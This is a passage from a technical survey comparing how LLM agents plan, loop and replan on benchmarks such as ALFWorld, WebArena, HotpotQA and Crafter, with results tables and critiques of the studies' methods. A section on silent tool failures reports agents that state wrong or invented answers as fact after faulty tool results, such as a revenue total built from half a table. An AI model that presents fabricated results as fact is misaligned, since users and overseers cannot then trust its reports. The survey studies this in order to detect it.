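| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 |

Tripling the number of attempts changed success by between −0.3 and +12.9 points. On ALFWorld, the search executor did better than three ReAct runs, even when a success in any of the three counted. A plausible reason is that its plans are designed to cover different places, while repeated ReAct runs may search the same ones. On WebArena, at least one of the three ReAct runs succeeded about as often as the search executor did, but the judge often failed to pick the successful run. Extra attempts on websites are therefore much less useful if the agent can't tell which one worked.

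The search executor also has the advantage of resetting the environment before it tries each plan, which puts the tomato back in the fridge. Most deployed agents cannot do this. An agent on a real website, for example, may be unable to undo a purchase or recall a sent email.

Spending more tokens on reasoning did not reliably help either. Oota and colleagues had each model choose one of the four executors for a task, with extended reasoning switched on or off for that choice. Extended reasoning lowered DeepSeek's success from 72.1% to 65.6% on ALFWorld and from 46.0% to 38.4% on WebArena. Qwen's results changed by a point or less, and Gemma's rose by 3.7 points on ALFWorld.

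### Agents that rarely look

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared planning in advance with acting step by step on tasks where software could check every action. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. In one simple task, the agent must move all of a region's web traffic onto one server and switch off the other, which takes at least four actions.

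The models read descriptions in ordinary language, while a hidden PDDL version of each task determined which actions were possible. A solution counted only if every action was possible when the agent took it and the final state met the goal. The offline models wrote a complete plan from the description. The online agents used tools to read the description, inspect the current state and act, and their run ended if they tried an impossible action.

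The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each method completed, followed by the average number of tokens per run. The token averages also include 10 tasks with no solution.

| Model | Direct plan | Plan after written reasoning | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5%, 1,400 | 27.5%, 4,400 | 7.5%, 19,700 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5%, 1,400 | 77.5%, 3,800 | 40.0%, 40,200 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0%, 1,500 | 22.5%, 4,100 | 12.5%, 15,500 |
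| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0%, 1,600 | 62.5%, 4,800 | 32.5%, 27,000 |

For every model, ReAct used at least ten times as many tokens as a direct plan and solved fewer tasks. The two ReAct agents that used the most tokens also solved the most tasks, but partly because an impossible action ended a run early and kept its token count low. Two agents more elaborate than ReAct, one with a memory for lessons and one with a critic, never did better than ReAct.

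This result is poor evidence against loops in tasks that need exploration, because the rules were known, the results of actions were predictable, and four tool calls gave an agent all the information it needed. The agent could then have written a complete plan and carried it out, so working step by step did not force it to do worse than an offline planner. The researchers' preferred explanation is that the agents committed to individual actions before they had a complete plan.

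The results show that an agent can have access to useful observations and not request them. A successful action returned only a confirmation, so an agent had to request the new state to see it. The agents requested the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and they never requested it in 58% of the runs in which they took any action. About two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

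The rule for ending these runs gave the agents no chance to recover from an error. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that reporting impossible actions instead of ending the run would favour online agents. They also chose older models without extended reasoning, so the gap may be a different size for current models.

The agents also rarely recognised unsolvable tasks. In the 10 such tasks, including one in which a robot could never pick up a ball, the online agents correctly reported the problem in 10 of 120 runs and the offline planners in 22 of 240. Most online runs on these tasks ended with an impossible action.

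### Checking a customer-service plan in advance

If impossible actions are a common cause of failure, checking the plan before the agent acts might help. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefix Executability* on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks with a simulated customer. They measured whether each run stayed executable, meaning that every tool call up to a given point was valid. For example, an agent might try to delete a contact by phone number when the tool needs the contact's stored identifier. The tool rejects the call, the agent looks up the identifier, and the second attempt works. The task succeeds, but the run still counts as failing at its first call.

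One agent used ordinary ReAct, and another followed a plan that a model wrote at the start. A third followed a plan that a checker had examined for missing information, unavailable tools and steps in the wrong order. If the checker found a problem, the planner revised the plan before the agent contacted the customer.

| Model | Measure | ReAct | With a plan | With a checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
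| GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| | Runs with no invalid call | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| | Tokens per task | 86,000 | 95,000 | 98,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | Tasks solved | 46% | 49% | 45% |
| | Runs with no invalid call | 84% | 79% | 81% |
| | Tokens per task | 142,000 | 161,000 | 180,000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tasks solved | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| | Runs with no invalid call | 52% | 60% | 51% |
| | Tokens per task | 374,000 | 412,000 | 399,000 |

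Checking the plan had no clear benefit. With GPT-5.4, it took 22% more time than using an unchecked plan. The small differences in success could easily be due to chance, since each GPT result has a margin of error of about 8 points. In a separate test, the versions with and without checking started each task from the same plan, and GPT-5.4 could check up to five drafts. The share of tasks solved did not change, and the share of runs with no invalid call rose by 0.6 points. Checking used about 40,700 more tokens and took almost three minutes longer per task.

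Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that customers' replies and database changes can make an advance plan out of date, although they did not test this explanation. The results also suggest a simpler one, at least for GPT-5.4. Only 9 of its 164 ReAct runs contained an invalid call, yet it failed 57% of the tasks, so most of its failures must have involved valid calls that did not accomplish the task. A checker can confirm that the cancellation tool exists and needs an order number, but before the conversation starts, it may have no information about which order the customer wants to cancel.

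Checking did prevent many invalid calls on two other tests, where the planner could work out more of the steps in advance. On a sample of multi-step function-calling tasks, checking the plan raised the share of GPT-5.4 runs with no invalid call from 47% to 94%. The agent solved 94% of the tasks with or without the check, because it usually recovered from errors when the plan was unchecked. On ToolSandbox, which simulates tools such as a contact list, checking raised the share of runs with no invalid call from 48% to 94%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 69% to 63%. A check like this is most useful when a failed call is expensive or hard to reverse.

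## Keeping a full plan and revising it only after a failure

An agent can start on its plan without checking all of it first, then rewrite the rest if a step fails. This keeps most of the savings of single-pass planning, as long as the harness can detect failed steps.

### How replanning on failure works

The harness needs only a short program:

```
plan = model(question)
while plan has steps left:
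    result = run(next step)
    if result is an error or is empty:
        plan = model(question, steps and results so far)
```

In the Instagram example, the fourth tool call fails because of the wrong name for head counts. By then, the replanning agent has made one planning call and an agent in a loop has made four. Both have the same history, so both can correct the name and finish. The replanning agent makes two planning calls in total, and the looping agent makes five. In general, an agent that executes k steps, r of which fail, makes 1 + r planning calls if it replans only after failures and k if it plans in a loop.

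Otani and colleagues told the replanning model to add new steps after those already executed, without repeating or changing them. They also told it to continue the original plan if an empty result was valid. For example, a search for films meeting two unusual conditions may correctly find none. The harness therefore only flags a possible failure, and the model decides whether to change the plan.

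The ban on repeating a step makes sense for a database that always returns the same result, but not for a dropped connection. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) separates temporary errors, which should clear, from errors the agent cannot fix, such as a refused permission, after which it should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single correct response. The harness can use ordinary code to retry after a temporary error and call the planner only for errors that need judgement.

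### AdaPlanner's checkpoints

Sun and colleagues built an early version of this method, AdaPlanner, in 2023. The model writes its plan as Python code and ends each subgoal with an assertion, a line that tests whether a condition holds. If the test fails, the harness sends the model a report of where the agent is, what it is holding and its last three interactions. The model then rewrites the plan and chooses the step to resume from. The harness keeps the variables, so the agent doesn't have to start again.

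In one household task, the agent has to put clean lettuce on a dining table. It finds the lettuce on a countertop but then tries to clean it without going to a sink. The revised plan adds that trip and resumes at the third step. The agent can also use information from steps that go as expected. A function called `ask_LLM()` has the model pick out the name of the lettuce from a sentence that lists everything on the countertop.

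On 134 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo, AdaPlanner succeeded on 80.6% and ReAct on 47.8%. Much of this gap probably came from AdaPlanner writing its plans as code. When Sun and colleagues had it write them in ordinary language, its success rate fell from 81% to 46%, about the same as ReAct's.

### Twenty comparisons with a loop

Otani and colleagues used four models to compare replanning on failure with a loop. Two of the models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, reason at length before they answer. About two-thirds of the questions came from four knowledge-base tests, in which an agent must combine several database lookups. The 929 questions from KQA Pro came with 27 tools, and the 1,115 questions from GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ shared seven tools.

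The other 1,000 prompts each contained one to five HotpotQA questions. For these, the agent had one tool for searching Wikipedia and one for reasoning, both of which used GPT-4.1-mini to produce short answers. Both planners had the same tools and the same ten worked examples, and could make up to 30 tool calls. The researchers ran every combination three times.

Each cell shows, in order, the percentage of correct answers with a full plan, the percentage with a loop, and the loop's input tokens as a multiple of the full plan's.

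| Test | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 → 80.6, 2.7× | 83.4 → 84.8, 3.7× | 90.1 → 91.2, 4.6× | 90.8 → 87.0, 4.7× |
| GrailQA | 72.5 → 72.6, 2.0× | 72.2 → 74.0, 1.6× | 80.4 → 78.2, 2.3× | 84.5 → 69.1, 3.6× |
| WebQSP | 75.1 → 72.9, 3.2× | 78.0 → 78.4, 3.1× | 77.1 → 75.9, 3.7× | 81.5 → 79.9, 3.6× |
| GraphQ | 53.5 → 54.0, 1.6× | 62.0 → 59.4, 1.3× | 70.4 → 70.2, 2.0× | 74.9 → 57.7, 3.5× |
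| Combined HotpotQA | 57.2 → 60.4, 1.4× | 51.7 → 61.5, 1.4× | 60.5 → 59.3, 1.8× | 54.5 → 51.9, 1.9× |

In 17 of the 20 comparisons, the two methods were within four points of each other. In the other three, the loop raised Qwen3's score by 9.8 points on HotpotQA and lowered Gemini-3-Flash's by 15.4 on GrailQA and 17.2 on GraphQ. When Otani and colleagues used a regression to adjust for question difficulty, the loop had a statistically significant advantage on HotpotQA with both GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. Their conclusion that the loop has no clear advantage in accuracy is therefore too strong for HotpotQA.

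The loop used more input tokens in every comparison, from 1.3 to 4.7 times as many, with a median of about 2.5. The ratio was generally largest on KQA Pro, where the loop resends all 27 tool descriptions in every round.

The results for output tokens are less clear. Otani and colleagues write that full plans also save output tokens with both reasoning models, but their table shows this only for GPT-5-mini, which generated 1.4 to 2.2 times as many in a loop as with a full plan. Gemini-3-Flash generated fewer in a loop on all five tests. However, its counts are as low as 283 tokens per question, so they may leave out its hidden reasoning. If they do, the table can't show which approach used fewer output tokens with that model.

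Planning in full saves input tokens, but the extra output can cancel much of that saving. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini read 44% more tokens in a loop than with a full plan but generated only a fifth as many. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the loop costs about 19% more, and prompt caching could make it cheaper than the full plan.

The choice of questions also favours full plans. For HotpotQA, the researchers used a model to remove bridge questions in which a step could return several candidates, because the agent would then have to check each one. The remaining questions mostly need results that fill a slot, and a full plan can use placeholders for these. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and say that a loop may still be better for exploration.

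### Deeper plans and stricter tools

Otani and colleagues tested whether a loop does better on long or complicated plans. They used a logistic regression, which models how the odds of a correct answer depend on several factors. In the model, p is the probability of a correct answer, d is the depth of the plan, and b is its breadth, which is the number of tool calls divided by the depth (4/3 for the Instagram question). L is 1 for a loop and 0 for a full plan.

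- log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d + β₂b + β₃L + β₄dL + β₅bL + controls

Depth and breadth are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and the controls include question type. β₄ would be positive if a loop handled deep plans better than a full plan did, and β₅ would be positive if the loop handled broad plans better.

Greater depth lowered accuracy significantly for every model on every group of tests, and greater breadth did so in all but one case. Of the 24 values of β₄ and β₅ across the models and tests, seven differ significantly from zero. Six of these are negative, meaning that accuracy fell more with the loop than with a full plan. If GPT-4.1-mini had 80% accuracy on KQA Pro questions of average depth, the estimated effects would put its accuracy on questions one standard deviation deeper at about 68% with a full plan and 62% with a loop.

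The researchers also made the tools stricter. Normally, the knowledge-base tools accept a name close to the correct one, such as `employees` for `employee_counts`, and the search tool reads the ten best passages. In the stricter version, names had to match exactly and the search tool read only one passage. For the three models other than Gemini-3-Flash, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points with full plans and 3.3 with loops. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy fell by 3.6 points with full plans and 9.6 with loops.

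So the loop did not have the advantage one might expect when plans were complicated or tools failed. However, many of these tool failures returned an error or nothing, which triggers replanning.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Gemini-3-Flash's losses seem to come partly from repeating failed calls. The table shows the percentage of questions on which an agent repeated an identical call at least once, first with a full plan and then with a loop.

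| Model | GrailQA | GraphQ | Combined HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.7 → 1.1 | 0.8 → 1.4 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.6 → 2.2 | 1.6 → 1.1 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.3 → 3.0 | 0.3 → 3.1 | 6.3 → 39.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.9 → 29.3 | 0.0 → 35.8 | 5.9 → 45.5 |

With the stricter search tool, Gemini-3-Flash repeated a call on 66.9% of HotpotQA questions when it worked in a loop and on 13.9% when it worked from a full plan. One of these questions asks which of two directors, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and film producer. The first search finds only a passage about Richard Schlesinger, so the tool returns an error. In the loop, the model rewords the search twice, gets errors, and then repeats the third search. With a full plan, the model rewrites the searches for both directors, works on Albert, and then returns to Schlesinger with a more specific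 search for "the English film director John Schlesinger".

Otani and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The replanning agent has fewer chances to retry without thinking, and it may reconsider the whole approach because it has to write the rest of the plan each time. But the replanning prompt also forbids repeating a step, and the published prompt for the loop does not. That rule alone might explain much of the gap, so a fair test would give it to both agents.

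Repeated calls don't always lead to wrong answers. GPT-5-mini repeated calls on 39.5% of HotpotQA questions in a loop, yet its accuracy was only 1.2 points lower than with full plans. Repetition may also depend on how the agent makes its calls. Otani and colleagues had the models write calls as plain JSON text instead of using the providers' tool-calling interfaces.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used such an interface with six other models and found much less exact repetition. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, but did so with identical arguments in only 0.8% to 1.8%. Requiring three calls in a row is stricter than counting a single repeated call, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

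### Agents that never stop

Each repeated call wastes a round, and without a limit an agent may repeat it indefinitely. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever. Their tool flagged 74, and a manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. None of the confirmed loops had an effective limit on the part that repeated. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was retrying after an error without a limit.

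Replanning on failure can have the same fault. LiteRAG prompts a model for a plan and retries whenever it can't parse the reply, with no limit on the number of attempts. When the model returns an empty reply, a virtual assistant from NVIDIA adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, so the prompt grows with each attempt.

Most agent frameworks have settings to prevent this. LangChain has `max_iterations`, the OpenAI Agents SDK has `max_turns`, and LangGraph has a recursion limit. Developers can also cap retries, running time and tokens. But the limit has to cover the part that repeats. Capping one agent's turns doesn't help if an outer program keeps restarting it.

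Hou and colleagues looked for faults in code, so their count doesn't show how often agents run without stopping in practice. Afoud and Wu (*VReAct*, 2026) observed such runs directly in a very small pilot with an 8-billion-parameter model and five multi-hop questions. With a limit of 12 steps, all ten runs of two ordinary ReAct agents reached the limit without an answer. Without the limit, all ten runs kept calling the same tool until the provider cut them off.

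A third agent, which also had code to check its answers and block duplicate calls, answered four of the five questions and declined to answer the other. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that blocking duplicate calls alone may have prevented the endless runs.

### Wrong results that raise no error

The main weakness of replanning only after a failure is that a wrong result may not look like a failure. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns something inadequate for the task, with no indication to the agent or user. A harness that replans only after an error will therefore continue with the existing plan.

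Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into tools that read files, databases and web pages. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. Across four models, agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs where the planned fault was a shortened result. When the planned fault was a refused permission, they did so in 15.3% of runs. In another 78.1%, they either reported that they couldn't get the data or gave no answer.

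These agents worked in a loop, so the model read the shortened table, but it still accepted it. A loop lets the model check each result, but the model may not notice that one is wrong. Kraishan measured this by introducing one fault into each run of 24 multi-step tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. The loop therefore has an advantage over waiting for an error, but a much smaller one than if models noticed every wrong result.

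Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found much larger losses on 400 tasks with simulated tools. Some faults cleared when the agent called the tool again, and others were permanent. The wrong results had the right format but nonsensical values, such as a negative number of items in stock. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned of possible faults.

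| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77.0 → 76.3 | 71.3 → 68.8 | 56.5 → 55.5 |
| Temporary error | 49.0 → 75.5 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 36.5 → 44.3 |
| Permanent error | 27.0 → 39.5 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 22.8 → 25.3 |
| Temporary wrong result | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.5 → 9.3 |
| Permanent wrong result | 6.0 → 25.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 | 7.3 → 9.0 |

The warning helped Claude and Gemini a great deal but barely helped MiniMax deal with wrong results. In Kraishan's study, a line asking the agent to check each result made no difference to two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The two studies used different models and different faults, and a negative stock count is easier to recognise as wrong than a number that is 20% too high.

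### Better triggers for replanning

The simplest improvement is to have tools report when they fail. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure.

In Otani and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, the search tool included a model that read the passages and returned an error if they didn't support an answer. This is how it caught the mix-up between John and Richard Schlesinger. An ordinary search engine would have returned the passage about Richard without an error. The good results for replanning on failure therefore depend partly on a tool that does some of the checking a loop would otherwise do. A developer who switches to full plans with simpler tools may not get the same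 accuracy.

The model can also write its own tests into the plan, as in AdaPlanner. For the sales table, the plan could query the database for the number of matching rows, then compare that with the number of rows returned. This check needs no extra model call, but the model has to anticipate that rows might be missing.

Simple checks can miss errors in how the steps fit together. Answering one of Afoud and Wu's questions requires identifying the son of an Italian navigator who explored the east coast of a continent for England. The second step of the plan returned the wrong person, Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The third step was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" in that result, and it returned James Cook. Each result passed every check because it was not empty, had the right type for its own step and appeared in a retrieved passage. Afoud and Wu propose also checking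 that each result has the type the next step needs. This check would have stopped the plan at the third step, since Caviglia is not a region, but they haven't built it yet.

Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model as a monitor, along with code that compared the agent's final answer with what the tools had returned. If the answer failed a check, the agent could revise it once. The share of runs with correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share with fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version that asked a model whether the answer was fabricated did much worse. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

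Even the improved monitor can miss a wrong tool result that raises no error, which is where replanning on failure most needs an extra check. It starts reviewing individual steps only after an error has appeared, and its answer-checking code assumes that the tools' output is correct. It would probably accept $32,000 as the total revenue, because that is the right sum for the rows the tool returned. The monitor also averaged 6.4 model calls per run for its step-by-step reviews, compared with 11 steps by the agent itself, so adding a similar monitor to a full plan could cancel much of the saving.

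## How often to plan on long tasks

In a simple iterative loop, the model reads the last observation and plans the next step in the same call. On a task with hundreds of steps, an agent can read every new result but plan less often. For example, an agent in a survival game might look at its surroundings before every move but write a plan such as "find iron, then build a furnace" only every ten moves. The developer or the model then has to decide how often to plan.

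### The gain and cost of a new plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) formalize this decision in *Learning When to Plan*. At step t, the model has a context cₜ, which contains the current observation and recent history, and an existing plan pₜ₋₁. It either writes a new plan pₜ or keeps the old one, and then chooses an action. Let V(c, p) be the agent's expected future reward in context c with plan p, and let E be the average over the plans the model might write.

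- Planning advantage: A_plan(cₜ) = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)]
- Cost of planning: C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The agent should write a new plan only when the planning advantage outweighs the resources needed to replan. Unlike the value of information in decision theory, the planning advantage can be negative, because the model may replace a good plan with a worse one.

C_tokens grows with the length of the plan. C_latency is the harm done by waiting for it, which is zero in a game that pauses while the model writes. C_noise is the harm from changing plans too often:

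- C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

Here f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. If Q runs from 0 to 1, C_noise is zero for an agent with perfect plans, however often it plans. With Q at 0.8, planning twice as often raises C_noise as much as lowering Q to 0.6. Paglieri and colleagues use C_noise and the planning advantage to explain their results but never calculate either. The two also seem to overlap, since a bad new plan already lowers the expected reward.

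### Planning every few steps in two games

The researchers tested planning frequency in two games. In Partially Observable Graph Search (POGS), the agent moves through a network of numbered points towards a target. It sees only the connections near its current position, so it often runs into dead ends. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. The agent's score depends on how many of 22 achievements it unlocks.

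Llama 3.3 70B, with no extra training, played 100 rounds of each game at each planning frequency. One version never planned, and the others planned every k steps, with k set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. All versions received an observation at every step. Between plans, the model was prompted to choose an action using its last plan. The table shows three of the Crafter results.

| How often the agent planned | Score | Output tokens, on average |
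|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

In both games, success peaked at an intermediate planning frequency. On POGS, Paglieri and colleagues also counted how often the agent returned to where it had been two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most, and the one that never planned also backtracked a lot. They conclude that planning too often makes an agent keep changing its plan, but add that longer prompts may also distract the model.

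The differences on Crafter are small. If the score is the share of achievements unlocked, agents that planned every four steps unlocked about 0.8 more achievements than agents that never planned, and used 20 times as many output tokens. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and lost most of the gain.

The best frequency also depended on the model. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse on Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse on POGS with more planning, perhaps because the game was too easy for it to need plans. It also did badly on Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the one for its own reasoning. Some models may therefore do best with almost no planning, which fits poorly with Paglieri and colleagues' description of an intermediate "Goldilocks" frequency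 as a consistent trend.

Letting an untrained model decide when to plan did not work. When the prompt said to "plan only when necessary", models often planned at every step or not at all.

### Training a model to decide when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. First, they had the 70B model play 1,024 games of Crafter, planning at a fixed interval within each game that ranged from 2 to 12 steps across games. They used 16 planning prompts to vary the plans, then fine-tuned the 8B model on the actions and plans. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same games with the plans removed. In the second stage, each model played Crafter itself and learned through reinforcement learning, which made the outputs that earned rewards more likely. The planning model could write a plan before any action but did not have to.

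| Training | Score, never plans | Score, decides when to plan | Output tokens, decides when to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.286 | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 | 1,714 |

With both stages, the 8B agent scored 0.387, slightly above the untrained 70B model's 0.379, and used 85% fewer output tokens. However, the gap is less than a fifth of an achievement, and only the 8B model had trained on Crafter. The comparison with the 8B agent that never planned (0.298) is better evidence for planning, since both agents learned from the same actions.

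When trained by reinforcement learning without the examples, the planning agent performed worse than the agent that never planned and wrote over six times as many tokens as the fully trained agent. The researchers conclude that the model needs demonstrations of useful planning before it can improve through reinforcement learning.

Some of the benefit may come from training with plans rather than from using them during a game. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized the agent for each token of a plan, it planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that the model had absorbed much of the planning into its weights.

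The trained agent's timing was still far from ideal. According to a model used as a judge, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and had a good reason for 41% of its new plans. These groups may overlap, since the second can include plans that followed a completed one, so at least 39% of plans met neither test.

### Why PilotRL got the opposite result

In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to write a numbered list of steps and rewrite the remaining ones after each action. They tested how often to plan using Llama 3.1 8B on BabyAI, in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, and found that planning at every step was best.

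| Plan rewritten | Success | Steps taken, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.24% | 15.8 |
| Every two steps | 62.57% | 18.2 |
| Every five steps | 53.28% | 24.5 |

Planning every five steps cut success by 14.96 percentage points from 68.24%, a relative drop of 22%. The scoring may account for part of the drop. The 68.24% is also the model's main BabyAI score, which averages task completion with efficiency, so an agent probably loses points for taking more steps. DeepSeek-V3 both simulated the environment and judged the runs. People agreed with about 98% of a sample of its judgements, but that check did not cover the simulation. Lu and colleagues did not test an agent that never planned.

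Training probably explains much of the conflict. The PilotRL model had practised only with a plan rewritten after every action, so at longer intervals it had to work from older plans than it was used to. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of the same effect in reverse. It trained a model to write one long list of actions for each of two players in Overcooked, a cooking game. It then disrupted the game, for instance by making a player drop an item, and compared a single plan with replanning at two fixed intervals. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

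| Training | No regular replanning | Longer interval | Shorter interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 76.5 | 64.7 |
| Examples only | 81.4 | 29.9 | 17.5 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 82.3 | 23.5 | 23.5 |

Before training, regular replanning lowered completion by 6 to 18 points. After the model had learned to write plans for the players to carry out in full, regular replanning lowered completion by more than 50 points. The percentages in the first and last rows are consistent with samples of only 17 runs, so small differences there mean little, but that drop is too large to be chance. An agent evidently does best when it plans about as often as it did in training.

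Training can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained 70B model also did worse when it planned at every step. The level of detail in the plans may matter too. A PilotRL plan recommends an action for each step, so one unexpected obstacle can make the remaining steps wrong, while a Crafter plan to look for food can stay useful for many moves. Paglieri and colleagues note that detailed plans give clearer guidance but go out of date sooner.

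The effect of frequent replanning also depends on the environment. You et al. ran the same comparison in Honor of Kings, a team battle game with opponents who act on their own. The fully trained planner succeeded 71.4% of the time without regular replanning and 73.0% or 77.1% with it. These differences are within the margins of error, but frequent replanning clearly did not cause a collapse like the one in Overcooked.

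The effects of plan quality are harder to separate from those of training. The formula for C_noise predicts that weak planners suffer most from planning often, which fits the untrained 8B model's decline on Crafter. PilotRL started from the same model but trained it to write better plans, so better plans could explain why frequent planning helped. Better plans can raise the limit on what an agent can achieve. When a person wrote the plans, the trained Crafter agent collected a diamond after about 20 attempts, which it had never done with its own plans. Neither study trained one model on a mixture of planning intervals and tested it in both games, which would be needed to separate these causes.

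### Replanning when the situation has changed

An agent that replans at a fixed interval does so regardless of what happens during the task, although one plan may be useless after two steps and another still good after fifty. An agent that replans on failure reacts only after a step has gone wrong. A third option is a staleness score, which measures how much the situation has changed since the agent wrote its plan and can trigger a new plan before anything fails.

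In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) built a staleness score for HAZARD, a simulation in which an agent rescues objects from fire, flood or wind. Such simulators usually pause while the model computes a decision, but the researchers kept this one running at 30 frames per second. GPT-5 averaged four seconds per decision, or 120 of the 1,500 frames in a fire or flood. In fires, the share of the objects' value that GPT-5 rescued fell from 73% to 35%, and the share for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 77% to 10%. C_latency, which was zero in Crafter, can evidently be the largest drawback of planning.

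To avoid these delays, their agent writes a list of objects to rescue and works through it. Ordinary code compares the current state with the state when the model wrote the list:

- Staleness = λ_T S_T + λ_A S_A + λ_O S_O + λ_H S_H

The four S terms measure elapsed time, the agent's own movement, changes to the objects and changes in the hazard, and the λ terms are their weights. When the total reaches 0.6, the agent discards the list and prompts the model for a new one.

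Changes to valuable objects count for more. An object worth v has a weight of 1 + βv, where β is a number the developer chooses. If β is 1, an object worth 5 has a weight of 6, and two objects worth 1 have a weight of 2 each. S_O is then 6/10 = 0.6 if only the valuable object has moved, and 2/10 = 0.2 if only one of the others has.

Under time pressure, the list-writing planner rescued 40% of the value on average, compared with 25% for the best ordinary language-model agent, which used GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples raised the ordinary agent to 35%. The planner seems to use the same kind of fine-tuned model, in which case planning ahead added only about 5 points. Adding a second model to review actions in the background raised the planner's average to 44%. Zheng and colleagues did not compare the staleness score with a fixed replanning interval or with never replanning, so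 the score's own contribution is unknown.

In one fire, the ordinary GPT-5 agent kept switching targets and wasted time between them. Paglieri and colleagues describe this instability, and a delay before every decision makes it more harmful.

You and colleagues replaced the hand-written formula with a small neural network. It takes the objects and players involved in the remaining actions, their current state and what has changed, and outputs the probability that the agent needs a new plan. This is a sensible improvement, since a change matters only if it affects the rest of the plan. In the disrupted version of Overcooked, the fully trained system completed 94.1% of tasks with this detector and 82.3% without it, a difference of about two runs. The planner trained only on examples, which completed 88.7% with the detector and 81.4% without it, gives better evidence because its percentages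 are consistent with a sample of 97 runs. In Honor of Kings, the detector raised success from 71.4% to 86.3%, while replanning at the better of the two fixed intervals reached 77.1%.

Other recent triggers mainly reduce the number of calls. The agent in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) works with a partner and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. In one setting, it replanned 2.0 times per game and earned a reward of 1,533. Replanning every ten steps produced 43 new plans and a reward of 1,490, and letting a second model decide when to replan produced 119 new plans and a reward of 1,480. The extra plans in this setting were wasteful, but they lowered the reward by only about 3%.

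*Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot agents that replan in response to progress reports. Depending on the robot's control model, this approach took an average of 0.2 to 2.0 calls during a task, compared with 57 to 110 when a model checked every five steps. After replanning, the agents succeeded 34% to 61% of the time.

### How far ahead to commit

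How often an agent has to replan also depends on how much of its plan is guessed. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Coin Collector, a text game in which the agent must fetch a coin from a named room without knowing how the nine rooms connect. A conservative agent plans only as far as the rooms it has observed. An aggressive agent guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin and replans when a move fails.

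Both agents solved similar shares of the problems. Without information about typical layouts, the aggressive agent saved few model calls and made far more failed attempts. When it had layout statistics (for example, that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of layouts), it needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agent. But when it wrote out its actions directly, it generated more output tokens, because each plan went all the way to the coin.

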